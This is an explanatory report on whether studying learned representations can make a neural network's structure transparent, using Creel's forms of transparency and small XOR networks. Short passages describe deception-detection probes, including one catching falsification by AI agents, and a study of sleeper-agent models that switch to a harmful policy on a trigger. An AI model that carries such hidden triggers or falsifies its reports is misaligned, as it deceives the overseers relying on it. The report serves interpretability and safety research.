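# Can the study of learned representations make the structure of a neural network transparent?

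## What structural transparency requires, and how it applies to a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer assembles from a very large number of simple operations and adjusts automatically until its outputs fit a set of examples. Such networks play Go, predict how proteins fold and write text. The people who build them can look up every number inside them, but mostly still cannot say how the network arrives at an answer. Philosophers of science call this condition opacity, and its opposite transparency. One family of research methods tries to reduce opacity by studying learned representations, which are the patterns of internal activity that inputs produce in a trained network and the properties of the input that those patterns encode. Whether these methods can make a network's structure transparent depends on what structural transparency requires. Kathleen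 Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, gave an answer for computer programs in general, and philosophers have since applied it to neural networks.

### Units, weights and training

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each of its numerical inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. Its output, a = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), is called its activation for those inputs. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) defines a network as the repeated composition of such units. The paper concentrates on feed-forward networks, in which units are arranged in layers and connections run in only one direction. The activations of one layer form a vector, which supplies the inputs of the next layer.

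The designers choose the architecture, which includes the number of units, their arrangement and their activation function, but training sets the weights. An architecture therefore defines a family of possible networks, and training selects one member. Training needs a loss function, which measures how far an output lies from the correct label, and a learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, which changes the weights step by step to lower the average loss on the training examples. The developers then test the trained network on examples they had held back. No one writes down the rules by which the network should sort images or continue a sentence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper on the field that looks for causal explanations of what networks compute, stress that this is far from ordinary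 engineering because no human wrote the blueprint.

For example, a network small enough to set by hand can take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. Its units are perceptrons, which Rosenblatt described in 1958. Each outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Unit A gives both inputs a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 0.5, so it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Unit B has the same weights and a threshold of 1.5, so it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output unit gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1, and has a threshold of 0.5. When one input is 1, only A is active and the output is 1. When both are 1, B cancels A and the output is 0.

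A second network has units C and D in place of A and B. C outputs 1 when only the first input is 1, and D outputs 1 when only the second is. The output unit outputs 1 if either C or D does. The two networks give the same output for all four possible inputs, but they compute it by different rules.

### Three forms of transparency

Creel starts from scientific computing. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider keep about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second. Some of them called the prospect of leaving that choice to deep learning a nightmare, because they could no longer check the criteria. Creel sets aside opacity from secrecy or a user's lack of training and considers only what stays opaque to skilled people with full access. She argues that they need transparency to explain phenomena scientifically and to detect artifacts, results the designers neither expected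 nor wanted.

Functional transparency, which she also calls algorithmic, is knowledge of which algorithm the whole system carries out. For the first small network, this means knowing that it follows the rule "at least one, unless both". Someone who knew only the table of inputs and outputs would not know this, since the second network has the same table. Genetic programming creates programs by recombining and mutating the fittest ones, and the resulting algorithm is often too long and unintuitive for people to understand. Climate models lose functional transparency through kludges, which are local patches that programmers add to make the model run, without a theoretical reason.

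Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm, which means knowing the code's subcomponents, how they are related, and how they produce the result. Being able to read the code is not enough. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

Creel claims that each of the three kinds of transparency can occur without the others. One algorithm can be realised in many ways, so knowing the algorithm does not reveal the parts. Doubling every weight and threshold in the small network, for instance, changes all the numbers but not the rule. In Creel's best example, from cosmology, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey knew what their software was meant to compute. They still found previously unknown coding errors when they implemented the same correlation-function model with two standard packages,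 CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. Run transparency can also be missing when the other two are present. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal that fault.

A method can improve one form of transparency without improving the others. Creel credits LIME, a technique for explaining single predictions, with improving functional transparency, and the image visualisations of Google's DeepDream with improving run transparency. She credits neither with improving structural transparency.

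### What stepping through a system leaves out

Her conception of structural transparency took shape against three earlier proposals, each of which has some pull when the system is a neural network.

Paul Humphreys, in a book of 2004 on computational science, asked that one be able to decompose a model into modular steps, each of them methodologically acceptable alone and in combination with the others. He described computations as opaque when they run too fast and are too complex for people to follow, and imagined slowing one down until a human could examine every step. Creel replies that speed is beside the point. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, and anyone can read the logs afterwards. Length is a more serious obstacle, since checking a long computer-aided proof line by line could take more than a human lifetime. But suppose that someone had the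 time. She would know each step and might still not understand how the steps interact to bring about the algorithm, or how much each one contributed to the result. (Humphreys himself concluded that where opacity is ineliminable, computational science should stop insisting on transparency.)

A stricter version of the same idea comes from machine learning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to a prediction. This limits a model's size more than its kind, so a deep enough decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation can be explained intuitively. His third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, which differs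 from what Creel means by the phrase.

She considers the time limit an improvement on Humphreys but objects that being able to trace one path through a program does not make the whole program transparent. A program may have one path that anyone can trace, such as one that leads straight to an error message, while the rest is impenetrable. If the requirement is instead that a person be able to trace every path, there are infinitely many inputs to try, and nobody could know that they had covered all the paths without a map of the program. Software engineers draw such maps as diagrams that show the parts and how their interactions support the algorithm. She therefore prefers "knowledge of relations between the subcomponents" to any collection of traces. She concedes that Lipton's wording is ambiguous and that he may have meant every path.

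The objection has to be modified for neural networks. A program with branches leaves some of its code unused on any given run, but a plain feed-forward network has no branches, so every run uses every weight. Tracing one run therefore covers all the parts, but it can still fail to show what they do. In the first small network, for example, the input (1, 0) sets A to 1, B to 0 and the output to 1, so B seems to do nothing. Only the input (1, 1) shows what B does.

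Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, writing on climate models in 2010, proposed a third criterion, that one understands a simulation when one can identify how far each sub-model contributes to its successes and failures. Creel treats this as a thin version of structural transparency, because it does not require anyone to know how the sub-models relate to each other. Her example is Ray Fair's 1978 model of American elections, which traces the governing party's re-election to a strong economy without showing the process that links the two. The example is not ideal, since the missing explanation concerns voters and not the workings of the model. The small network is a clearer example. Without B, it errs only on the input (1, 1). Someone could therefore attribute the network's success on that input to B without knowing that B works by cancelling A.

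### A four-part test

Creel never draws up a list of conditions. Her text does support a reading in four parts, which yields a test for any method that might provide structural transparency:

1. The method identifies the parts of the system.
2. It establishes the relations between the parts as contributions, meaning what one part does to another or to the output. A resemblance between parts is not enough.
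3. The parts and their relations together explain how the result comes about.
4. The account covers the system, and not just one path from an input to an output.

The first two conditions come from her remarks on mechanistic explanation. She says that every variety of it requires identifying parts and the causal relationships among them. The second condition also addresses her complaint that a trace does not show how much each step contributed. The third is close to her definition of structural transparency, and the fourth restates her objection to Lipton.

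This report adds the contrast between contribution and resemblance to her wording because two units in a network can have the same activations but contribute differently to the output. Suppose the first small network had one more unit, E, with the same input weights and threshold as B but a weight of zero to the output unit. E would have the same activation as B on every input, so a researcher who compared activations would find a perfect match. But E would contribute nothing to the output, and a map that gave the two units the same role would be wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a paper in interpretability research, gives conditions close to the first two. Under its definition, a valid mechanistic explanation refers to real entities within the model and identifies a step-by-step causal chain rather than a statistical correlation.

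The small network passes the whole test, which shows at least that the standard is coherent for neural networks. Its parts are three units, anyone can state what each does to the output unit and when, and there are only four possible inputs. Large networks will presumably meet the conditions only to some degree or in some region, if at all. Creel allows for this, since she calls the decomposition that Humphreys wanted a partial form of structural transparency.

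### From written code to learned weights

Creel's definition refers to code, which in a machine-learning system could mean either the program that does the training or the trained network, whose weights are the nearest thing to its text. Creel notes this and applies functional transparency to both the learning algorithm and the learned one. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, regard the training procedure as algorithmically and structurally transparent, and point out that students in a first course often have to program it themselves. Stein and Raidl still find plenty of opacity in training, because even researchers with full access do not understand how the weights evolve. These claims are compatible, since the first concerns the procedure and the second its dynamics. Neither affects the transparency of the trained network, which is the object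 that representation research studies.

Researchers have complete access to a trained network, but they still struggle to understand it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since every weight on every connection can be inspected, even if there are billions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that observations of a network are exact, experiments on it are perfectly reproducible, and a researcher can intervene at any point in the computation to arbitrary precision. They compare this to a biologist knowing the precise reactions in every cell of the body.

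Creel says that a map of subcomponents is useful when a program has modules of some size, but would be insufficient where the functional units are "tiny, simple, and numerous", as the neurons of a deep network are. Someone with the weights and the input could trace how thousands of neurons respond to a new image, layer by layer, and so predict how the network will classify it. Creel grants that in this sense, at least for smaller networks, one knows how the algorithm is instantiated. But an observer could not learn from the trace why the classification succeeded, how much each neuron contributed, or why another network might classify differently.

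A list of units and weights satisfies the first of the four conditions but only seems to satisfy the second. A weight is a very local relation between two units, the factor by which one unit's activation enters the other's sum. Its effect depends on everything else that enters that sum and on what later layers do with the result. Even in a linear model, which has only one layer of weights, a single weight is unsafe to read by itself. Lipton warns that the association between vaccination and flu risk in such a model may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

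A comparison in Duede and Davey suggests that size alone does not explain why a network is opaque, since a very long computation can be transparent while a much quicker one is not. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved by computer that four colours are enough for any map. Their program had to verify 1,834 separate graphs and ran for more than a month, and no human can check the resulting proof step by step. Duede and Davey nevertheless count the program as both algorithmically and structurally transparent. It checked each graph the way its makers would have, so at every moment they could in principle say which graph it was considering and how far the check had got. Duede and Davey then imagine a network, trained on graphs with known answers, that returns results for all 1,834 after a minute or so. One might be able to say which graph the network is processing, but not how it evaluates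 that graph.

### Whether one must know the algorithm first

Duede argues that a trained network lacks structural transparency because its algorithm is unknown. Training develops the algorithm autonomously, he argues, so we cannot know which one the network implements, and it is therefore unclear how the weights realise it. Duede and Davey likewise describe networks as opaque at the algorithmic level "and, thus, at the structural level". In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), Duede argues that structural opacity prevents anyone from directly evaluating how the units and weights relate to aspects of what the network models, while algorithmic opacity prevents anyone from directly evaluating whether they relate to it at all. He concludes that the question calls for less direct theoretical or empirical considerations, not that networks represent nothing.

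Functional opacity seems to imply structural opacity. If structural transparency is knowledge of how an algorithm is realised, then nobody can have it without knowing the algorithm. But this contradicts the claim that each form of transparency can occur without the others, and Creel's text is not entirely consistent on this point. Her passage on tracing neurons is part of her discussion of structural transparency, and one of the gaps she names there, the contribution of each neuron, is structural by her own definition. Yet she concludes that we lack functional transparency.

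Her argument that functional and structural transparency are independent is also stronger in one direction than in the other. The cosmology software shows convincingly that one can know the algorithm without knowing how it is realised. For the reverse case, she relies on the fact that any program can be decomposed line by line, which often leaves the algorithm obscure. This is true, but she has already called that kind of decomposition shallow, so it is a poor example of structural transparency without functional transparency.

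Her discussion of kludges suggests a better example. A climate modeller might know every patch in the code, what it acts on, and what would go wrong without it. She could then explain how the program produces its output, but she would have no high-level algorithm to report, because the patches follow no principle. A trained network might also lack such an algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics, though they also cite evidence that others learn genuine algorithms. The third condition of the test refers to the result rather than the algorithm because every network has outputs to explain, but some networks may have no compact rule for producing them.

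Where there is such a rule, the dependence that Duede describes is real, but the algorithm need not be known before the parts are studied. With handwritten software, the algorithm usually comes first, and the programmer can check the code against it. A trained network has no specification, so its algorithm may have to be discovered by studying the parts. In the small network, anyone who works out what A and B respond to, and how the output unit combines them, has found the rule. Nobody knows the algorithm in advance because training developed it without human authorship, but that doesn't mean nobody could find it out. Creel, writing about genetic programming, says only that the final algorithm can be difficult to understand.

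Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the task using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm and representations that achieve it, and the physical implementation. They say that multiplication by the weights belongs to the implementation, about which we know essentially everything, but that we lack knowledge of the levels above. Creel also builds on Marr, comparing functional transparency to his algorithmic level and run transparency to his hardware level. Structural transparency is between the two, and someone who has all the weights and wants to know what they do together is working at roughly that level.

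### Units, blocks and features

*On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of the field, names neurons, layers and blocks as the parts of a network through which one might understand it.

The boundaries between units are undisputed, but units have the drawback that Creel identified. Grouping them by eye does not obviously help, since she finds the modularity of neuron groups "fuzzy". Layers and larger architectural blocks are fewer, and the designers know exactly how they connect. However, every network with the same architecture shares them, including one with random weights that can do nothing useful. A block diagram therefore cannot explain what training added, and can at most suggest where to look for it.

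The third candidate is the learned feature, a property of the input that the network encodes. A feature direction is the pattern of activation that encodes it, which may span many units of a layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the variables that matter in a network's computation are features, and that these are generally neither neurons nor parameters. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit and then discover. This report calls the search for features representation-based analysis, a term that covers any method that studies a trained network through the activations its inputs produce. In the small network, the features coincide with units, as A encodes "at least one" and B encodes "both", but they need not do so in a network with billions of weights. A researcher can look up a weight but has to infer a feature from data, and the inference can be wrong.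 For features, therefore, even the first condition of the test is an empirical claim that needs evidence.

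## What probes, similarity measures and feature dictionaries measure

A claim about features is only as reliable as the method used to infer them from activations. It also depends on which of three senses of "related" researchers have in mind when they call two features related. Features are geometrically related if their directions, or the patterns of activation that go with them, are similar. They are statistically related if they tend to occur together or if a researcher can decode both from the same activations. They are causally related if one contributes to computing the other. Structural transparency requires identifying causal relations. Most of the methods below measure only geometric or statistical relations, which are easier to measure and might be evidence of causal ones.

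### A network with an idle unit

A network with three hidden units (units between the input and the output) is enough to keep the three senses apart. The hidden units use the activation function ReLU, which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with 0. The inputs a and b are each 0 or 1:

h1 = ReLU(a + b), h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1), h3 = ReLU(a), and y = h1 − 2·h2 + 0·h3.

| a | b | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
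|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Like the small perceptron networks described earlier, this one computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Unit h1 counts the inputs that are 1. Unit h2 is active only when both inputs are 1, and its weight of −2 then cancels the 2 from h1. Unit h3 copies input a, but its weight to the output is 0, so deleting it doesn't change the output. The hidden vectors for (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ only in h3, so the output is the same for both.

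### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers were decoding brain activity this way by the early 2000s. Several groups applied it to artificial networks around 2016.

To build a probe, a researcher runs the trained network on many inputs and records the activation vector h that one layer produces for each. She labels every input with the property of interest, for example whether a word is a noun. She then trains a classifier to predict the labels from the vectors, leaving the network's own weights alone, and tests it on inputs she held back. A linear probe has the form

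prediction = g(W·h + b),

where training sets the weights W and the constant b, and g converts the result into a label or a probability. For a yes-or-no property the probe computes a single score, s = w·h + b. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on catching sabotage and deception by language models, fits such probes by minimising the average of log(1 + e^(−t·s)), where t is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. This loss is small when the score is large and has the right sign. The vector w is the probe's feature direction, and s measures how far an activation vector lies along it.

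In the XOR network, the probe w = (0, 0, 1) with bias 0 returns a without error. The probe w = (1, 0, −1) returns b, because h1 − h3 is 0, 0, 1, 1 down the table. Deleting h3 leaves the network's output unchanged, but the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then produce identical hidden vectors, so no probe of any kind can identify a correctly on more than three of the four inputs. The original probe correctly showed that the activations contained a, but its success gave no information about how the network computes XOR.

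A single probe measures a statistical relation between activations and a label. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, warn that a layer may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later part of the network accesses. Two probes on the same layer can show a relation between features. The relation can be statistical, in that both properties can be decoded from the layer, or geometric, in that the two probe directions form a small angle. A different kind of experiment is needed to establish whether the network uses either property.

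Most probes are linear because an unrestricted probe would reveal too little about a particular layer. If each layer computes its activations only from the layer before, a powerful enough probe can decode from an early layer any property that is decodable from a later one. Ivanova and colleagues mention that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", since one might decode objects from retinal activity although the retina does not recognise objects. A linear probe comes closer to measuring what the next layer could easily pick out, because each unit in that layer also starts from a weighted sum. But the unit then applies a nonlinear function, and Ivanova and colleagues caution that a linear probe does not faithfully model what most layers do with their input.

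A probe can run in either direction. A decoder predicts the property from the activations and ignores unrelated variation. An encoder predicts the activations from the property, and so measures how much of their variation the property explains. The two can give very different results for the same layer. In the XOR network, linear decoders predict a, b and y perfectly from the hidden units. When encoders use each variable to predict the hidden units' activations, a explains 60 per cent of the variance, b 33 per cent and y only 7 per cent, although the layer's only purpose is to compute y.

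### Control tasks and selectivity

A second weakness of high accuracy is that the probe may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observed that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input. They proposed measuring how well a probe can learn tasks that have no linguistic structure.

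Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe has to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn so that each tag was about as common as in the real data. Each occurrence of the word then kept that tag regardless of context. The probe can do well on this task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

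selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on real tags and 71.2 per cent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on real tags but greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise. Cutting it to 10 units left accuracy on real tags at 97.2 per cent and lowered accuracy on random tags to 80.6. Dropout, which disables units at random during training, is the most popular way of restraining such probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

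Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. Linear probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make the identity of the word easier to access, which helps a probe on either task. A researcher who compared only accuracy would have favoured the first layer as the place where the network represents parts of speech.

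In the XOR network, a linear probe has no selectivity. The network's four hidden vectors do not lie in a common plane, so a probe with three weights and a constant can fit every labelling of the four inputs, including a random one. Low selectivity makes high accuracy poor evidence that the information is present, but it does not show that the information is absent, since h3 does encode a.

Later papers disputed the design of control tasks. A control task always gives "love" the same tag, although in a real corpus the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this and concludes that the best model for a control task would simply memorise the tags and guess the most frequent one for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the probe is entirely responsible for control accuracy. A representation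 that encodes which word it stands for already supplies much of what the control task needs. The probing technique introduced in that paper scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the paper indicated the opposite. Instead of subtracting control accuracy from accuracy on the real task, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses a measure that combines a probe's accuracy with its complexity, so that a property counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

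Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original method to part-of-speech tags in a corpus of African languages. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which activation vectors from a chain of reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them into a run, a procedure explained below. Vectors from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe might score well just by recognising position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors at the same position. It compared the original and control probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. All 50 probes beat their controls, by 0.284 on average for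 LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, so they detected more than position.

Much recent interest in probes comes from attempts to detect deception. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, notes that such probes reach AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but become fragile when the style of the text changes. Probes that Kumar trained on more varied styles recovered to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from their training data. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of cases when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, and 18.9 per cent when it allowed them on 1 per cent. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash replaying transcripts that Gemini had produced. This is a sensible design for a monitor, but it shows that a probe can succeed while revealing little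 about structure, since this one detected Gemini's falsifications without access to Gemini's activations.

### Representational similarity analysis

A probe tests for a property that the researcher has chosen. Similarity measures need no labels, because they compare how two sets of units arrange the same inputs. The oldest still in wide use is representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced for neuroscience in *Representational Similarity Analysis* (2008). Neuroscientists who wanted to test a computational model against brain recordings did not know which unit in the model corresponded to which measurement from the brain.

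The method avoids the problem by comparing distances. A researcher presents the same inputs to both systems and records a vector of activity for each input. Within each system she calculates the distance between every pair of vectors, which gives a table with one row and one column per input. She compares the two tables, for instance by correlating their entries. The systems may have different numbers of units, because the size of each table depends only on the number of inputs. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists comparisons between stages of processing within a single model among the method's uses.

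*Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* explains that the table of distances generalises linear probing, since it captures the information available to any linear decoder. The paper also notes that the table "abstracts from the roles of individual neurons". This abstraction makes it possible to compare a brain with a model, but it leaves out the roles of the parts, which structural transparency is about.

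The table of distances for the XOR network doesn't show which differences between hidden vectors affect the output. The squared distance between the hidden vectors for (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 1, and so is the distance between those for (0, 0) and (0, 1), but only the second pair has different outputs. Deleting h3 reduces the first distance to 0 and leaves the second at 1.

### Centred kernel alignment

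Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, turned the comparison of arrangements into a single number between 0 and 1. Let X be a table of activations with one row per input and one column per unit in a layer, and let Y be the same for another layer. After subtracting each column's mean, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

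where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX measures how far a unit in one layer varies together with a unit in the other, so the numerator adds up the squared covariation of all such pairs. The denominator makes the result independent of overall scale.

The formula compares units, and Kornblith and colleagues show that it also compares inputs. The entries of XXᵀ measure how similar each pair of inputs is in the first layer, and those of YYᵀ do the same for the second. Multiplying the corresponding entries and adding them up gives ‖YᵀX‖², the same total as comparing every unit in one layer with every unit in the other. CKA therefore measures both how units vary together and how similarly the two layers arrange inputs.

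CKA does not change if someone rotates the activation space or reorders its units, but it does change if someone stretches some directions more than others. Canonical correlation analysis, an older family of measures, is unaffected by both. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any such measure gives the same result for every representation whose activations span as many dimensions as there are inputs. They also trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design from different random starting weights, and tried to match each layer with its counterpart in the other networks. CKA found the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15.1 per cent for the best variant of canonical correlation.

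They also compared the layers of single networks. Doubling the depth of a simple image classifier improved its accuracy, but adding more layers after that reduced it. In a version eight times the original depth, CKA indicated that more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last one. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each layer as a probe. The probes' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were adding little. This is a useful finding about the network's structure, though only at the coarse level of layers, and it required both methods.

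The similarity between two layers does not necessarily show how much one contributes to the other. In the XOR network, the CKA is 0.78 between the inputs and the hidden layer but 0.08 between the hidden layer and the output, even though the output depends only on the hidden layer. The second value is low because the hidden vectors vary mostly with a and b separately, while the output weights cancel that variation and keep the small part that corresponds to XOR. Deleting h3 changes the two values to 0.69 and 0.10, although the network still computes the same function in the same way.

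Recent work uses CKA mainly to compare models. *RL's Razor* (2025), which examines why models forget less when retrained with reinforcement learning, uses it alongside a variant that counts only inputs that are near neighbours in both representations. Barez and colleagues report that most of the evidence for the claim that separately trained networks converge on the same representations comes from similarity measures, and that recent studies have found those results fragile. Kornblith and colleagues themselves called the problem of measuring similarity ill-defined, because it is not clear which aspects of a representation an index should measure.

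### Concept vectors

A concept vector is a feature direction that a researcher constructs from examples of a concept. The simplest version needs no classifier. The researcher averages the activation vectors of inputs that have the concept, averages those of inputs that lack it, and subtracts:

v = mean of h (with the concept) − mean of h (without it).

The dot product h·v then scores how strongly a new input expresses the concept. To compare two concepts, the researcher computes the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

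Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the prompt, and then follow a harmful policy. The researchers used pairs of short dialogues in which the model is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and the reply is either yes or no. Subtracting the average activations for one reply from those for the other gave a direction that identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the dialogues contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that this works because the activations for triggered and untriggered inputs lie so far apart that many directions separate them. If so, the direction's success gives no particular reason to think that the network uses it.

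Geometric relations between concepts can also depend on how one finds their directions. In the XOR network, subtracting averages gives the directions (1, ½, 1) for a and (1, ½, 0) for b. These are about 42 degrees apart, which suggests that the network represents a and b as similar, even though they are statistically independent across the four input pairs. But the probes that return a and b exactly have the directions (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), which are 135 degrees apart. The angles differ because a difference of averages includes everything that changes along with a concept, and h1 and h2 rise with both a and b, while a probe for b has to subtract the effect of a.

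For the concept "the output is 1", subtracting averages gives the vector (0, −½, 0). The average of h1 is the same whether the output is 1 or 0, so its component is 0, although the network cannot compute XOR without h1. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0) have the same value along this direction, even though their outputs differ. Researchers now use concept vectors to detect behaviour and to steer it by adding the vector to the activations during a run. Steering is an intervention, so the resulting change in the output provides evidence that the vector alone does not.

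### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors find only the properties that someone thought to look for. Looking at one unit at a time avoids this limitation, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), an overview of the field, explains that a single unit is often polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these concepts by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

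Neuroscientists and signal engineers developed the underlying technique, sparse dictionary learning, in the 1990s, and applied it to photographs of natural scenes. Barez and colleagues date its use on language models with billions of parameters to about 2024. The sparse autoencoder carries out two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the dictionary directions in the proportions that z gives:

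z = σ(W·h + b), and ĥ = D·z.

The columns of D are the directions. There are usually several times as many of them as the layer has dimensions. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(|z₁| + |z₂| + …),

averaged over activations from a large body of text. The term ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error, and the rest is a penalty that makes it expensive to use many directions at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. Counting the non-zero coefficients would be a more direct penalty, but the count does not change gradually as the coefficients do, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Developers also fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions, without becoming any sparser.

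The penalty also makes coefficients too small, even when a feature is clearly present. Newer versions reduce this problem by keeping only the k largest coefficients (k is typically between 32 and 150) or by learning a threshold for each feature, below which it counts as inactive. Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries published in 2025 for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses learned thresholds. Barez and colleagues add that better scores for reconstruction and sparsity do not reliably make a dictionary more useful for other purposes. They also note that 10 to 50 per cent of the features in a poorly tuned dictionary may almost never become active.

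A sparse autoencoder outputs a list of unlabelled numbers, the coefficients of its features. To interpret a feature, researchers or automated tools collect the inputs on which its coefficient is highest and look for what those inputs have in common. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) instead uses dictionary features to decompose the output of a probe, to separate what the probe reads from what drives the model's behaviour.

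Two features in a dictionary can be related geometrically or statistically. The geometric relation is the angle between their directions. Since each direction has length 1, the cosine of this angle is the dot product dᵢ·dⱼ. A small overlap is weak evidence that two features are related, because a layer with d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to each other, so a larger dictionary must contain some that overlap. The statistical relation is co-activation, which is how often two coefficients are non-zero on the same input compared with how often this would happen by chance.

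One can treat the three hidden units of the XOR network as a small dictionary. Their directions are at right angles, so they are geometrically unrelated. But h3 is active on only two inputs, and h1 is active on both of them. The activations of h1 have a correlation of 0.71 with those of h3 and 0.82 with those of h2. Someone who looked only at these correlations would see three closely related features and could not tell that h3 does nothing.

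None of the three helps compute another, either. The units within a layer of a feed-forward network are not connected to each other, so features from the same layer cannot affect one another within one run. When two of them occur together, the cause must be in the inputs or in earlier layers. They may also contribute jointly to something later, as h1 and h2 do, but co-activation does not show that.

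The sparsity penalty also affects which co-activations can be found. Suppose that two features at right angles always occur together, each with a coefficient of 1. Listing them separately incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single direction halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with a coefficient of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours merging features that always occur together, so the dictionary may not list them as two features. Dictionaries can also vary from one training run to the next, which raises the separate question of whether a network has one correct set of parts.

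### Activation patching

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide research on the inside of networks into methods that observe and methods that intervene. Probes, similarity measures, concept vectors and dictionaries all begin as observation, since they record activations without changing them. Activation patching is the basic intervention. The researcher chooses a component, which may be a unit, a layer or a feature direction. She runs the network on an input x and records a measure of its behaviour, such as the score it gives to the right answer. Then she runs it on x again, but replaces the component's activation with a reference value and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The effect is the difference:

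effect = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with the component replaced),

where M is the chosen measure. The reference value usually comes from a run on a different input, one that adds or removes the information of interest. Some researchers use zero or the component's average activation instead.

Suppose that x is (1, 1), where the XOR network outputs 0, and that the reference values come from (0, 1). Replacing h3 changes its activation from 1 to 0 but leaves the output at 0. Replacing h1 reduces its activation from 2 to 1 and makes the output −1. Replacing h2 reduces its activation from 1 to 0 and makes the output 2. Replacing h1 and h2 together gives 1, the correct output for (0, 1). These four patching runs show that h1 and h2 affect the output and h3 does not, which no probe, distance or co-activation in the example could show.

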